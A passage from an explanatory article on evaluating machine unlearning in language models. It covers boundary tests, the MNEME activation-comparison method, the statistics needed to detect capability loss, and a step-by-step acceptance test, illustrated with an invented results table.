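SUITE's scores don't show how forget-only methods would perform, because all the methods tested had retain data. The team that built the benchmark also built the method that did best on it. In the first table, scores for the nearest subject move in steps of four points, as they would with 25 questions, so a small difference could be a single answer. Peleg and colleagues used another language model to rank the subjects by closeness and corrected the ranking by hand, but it may not match how the subjects are related within the tested model. It is also easier to draw a boundary around knowledge of a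 historical event than around hazardous virology, where somebody has to decide which ordinary biology should survive.

Ren and colleagues describe another boundary test that takes almost no effort to build, which is to place a question about forgotten material before or after an ordinary question in the same prompt. In earlier research, this stopped unlearned models from answering the ordinary question. A benchmark with only one question per prompt cannot detect this failure, although people often ask for several things at once.

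### Finding side effects inside the model

Every test so far requires somebody to choose the questions. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REVIVING YOUR MNEME*, try to find the affected subjects by comparing the activations of the original and unlearned models. Their system, MNEME, needs both sets of weights and a large body of general text, but neither the forget set nor the retain set. It works in four steps:

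1. Both models read the same text, about 200 million tokens, and a small network called a cross-coder learns to compress their activations at one layer into a list of features. Only about 100 of the roughly 100,000 features may be active for a token, which encourages each one to represent a single idea.
2. Separate decoders rebuild each model's activations from the features. If a feature has a large weight in the original's decoder and a small one in the other, unlearning has probably suppressed it.
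3. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reads the passages that activate a changed feature most strongly and describes what they have in common.
4. A language model then turns each description into a short subject label, such as "religion".

Kassem and colleagues tested this by removing WMDP's hazardous knowledge from three models with RMU, then comparing MNEME's labels with the MMLU subjects in which each model had lost accuracy. MNEME was 96% accurate on a three-billion-parameter Llama, 98% on Zephyr-7B and 92% on Llama 3 8B. Choosing subjects at random was 47% accurate, and asking GPT-4o to guess the related subjects was also much less accurate than MNEME.

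The experiment checked MNEME's predictions against MMLU, so it shows that MNEME can predict results on MMLU, but not that it can find losses MMLU misses. The unlearning results also include only accuracy, which doesn't distinguish missed subjects from false alarms.

In another experiment in the same paper, Kassem and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, then tried to identify the subjects in which its scores had fallen on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam. MNEME's accuracy was 92.2%, but its recall was only 63.0%, so it missed more than a third of the affected subjects. The comparison with chance is hard to interpret. The random method has a precision of 100%, which is possible only if every subject it could choose was affected. Accuracy and recall would then have to be equal, but MNEME's differ, so the rows of the comparison seem to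 use different scoring.

MNEME can suggest what to test, but it needs the finished unlearned model, so it can't predict damage before unlearning, which Su and colleagues' text features try to do. Training the cross-coder and labelling its features also takes far more computing than running MMLU, so the method makes most sense when the model is important and nobody knows where to look for damage. A feature connected with chemistry would be a reason to write chemistry questions, and the model's answers would show whether there was damage.

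### How many questions are enough

Many reported losses in capability are too small for the test used to measure them reliably. Tang and Khanna compared SimNPO with and without their extra term on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems scored by running the code. SimNPO scored 45.1% without the term and 41.5% with it, a difference of six problems. Like their other comparisons, this one measures the effect of the term, not of unlearning itself.

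If the two results were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.451 \times 0.549}{164} + \frac{0.415 \times 0.585}{164}} \approx 0.055$$

The drop of 3.7 points is 0.67 standard errors, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 7. On MBPP, another programming test about three times the size, the drop was 0.6 points. The results are consistent with no loss, but also with a loss large enough for programmers using the model to notice.

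To detect a true drop of this size with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each model would have to attempt

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 2{,}900$$

problems. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

Giving both models the same problems and comparing them one by one requires far fewer. Problems that both models solve, or both fail, then add no noise. What matters is the share of problems on which the two results differ, ψ:

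$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, \psi}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

If a tenth of the answers change, this calculation gives about 590 problems, of which roughly 40 would go from right to wrong and 19 from wrong to right. Researchers nearly always give both models the same problems, but they often publish only the two totals, so nobody else can do the paired calculation. HumanEval alone would still be too small, because with a tenth of the answers changing, it can reliably detect only drops of about seven points or more.

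A test that finds no significant drop has not shown that the ability survived, since a small enough test would almost never find one. A better approach is to decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, and to accept the model only if the data rule out a larger one. With a one-sided 95% limit, the rule is

$$\text{observed loss} + 1.645 \sqrt{\frac{\psi - (\text{observed loss})^2}{n}} < \text{margin}$$

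Suppose the margin is three points and a tenth of the answers change. On HumanEval, the allowance for sampling error is then about four points, which is more than the margin, so a model would fail even if it solved as many problems as before. The test would need about 690 problems to give an undamaged model an 80% chance of passing.

Testing more skills makes it harder for an undamaged model to pass them all. With ten independent skills and an 80% chance of passing each, it would pass all ten only 11% of the time. Raising the chance for each skill to 98% raises the chance of passing all ten to about 82%, but takes 2.2 times as many questions, or about 1,500 per skill in this example. A developer who can't collect that many should test fewer skills with enough questions for each, or accept wider margins.

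### An acceptance test

The following steps work without retain data, but they require prompts that were not used for replay or for choosing settings. They belong alongside the safety checks.

1. **Record a baseline.** Run the original model on every test with the same prompt format and settings that the unlearned model will use, and repeat any test that involves random sampling to see how much the score varies by itself. This is also the time to fix the margin for each skill. After repeated removals, the baseline should still be the original model and not the previous version. Ren and colleagues calculate that a 3% loss per request, which might look acceptable each time, adds up to about 45% after 20 requests.
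2. **Measure KL on a broad set of prompts and read the worst cases.** The prompts should include code, mathematics, long documents and several languages as well as ordinary conversation. A large set helps to find rare failures. If one prompt in 1,000 triggers gibberish, 500 prompts have a 61% chance of missing it, while 30,000 should contain about 30 examples. There is no natural threshold for the average, but the developer can compare it with the KL from a change that users already accept, such as storing the weights at lower precision.
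3. **Ask questions near the boundary.** These should include closely related subjects, sentences with the same form, harmless uses of the target's vocabulary, and prompts that combine a forbidden question with an ordinary one. The worst cases from the KL measurement, and MNEME's labels if they are available, can suggest further subjects.
4. **Have the unlearned model write.** Run its programs, check its final answers in mathematics, and have people or an AI judge compare its replies with the original's without knowing which is which. Record repetition and garbled text separately from wrong answers.
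5. **Compare each skill with its margin.** Use the paired calculation and keep the skills separate. An average would let a gain in general knowledge pay for a loss in programming.
6. **Decide.** Accept the model only if every skill passes.

The table applies the last two steps to invented results for a model that has lost its knowledge of dangerous viruses. The limits are one-sided 95% limits, in percentage points.

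| Skill | Questions | Answers changed | Observed loss | Lower and upper limits | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 14,000 | 8% | 0.4 | 0.0 to 0.8 | 1 | Pass |
| School mathematics | 1,319 | 12% | 1.0 | −0.6 to 2.6 | 3 | Pass |
| Programming | 164 | 10% | 0.0 | −4.1 to 4.1 | 3 | More problems needed |
| Harmless microbiology | 600 | 15% | 9.0 | 6.5 to 11.5 | 5 | Fail |

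The programming result is inconclusive, so the developer should test the model on more problems. To address the microbiology loss, the developer should change the model, for example by weakening the forgetting or adding replay text on harmless microbiology. If the loss persists at every useful level of forgetting, the developer has to choose between the removal and the skill, and should say so openly instead of widening the margin.

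Each repaired model needs to be tested on new questions. A model whose true capability loss equals the margin has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a developer tests ten such models in order to keep one that passes, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass.
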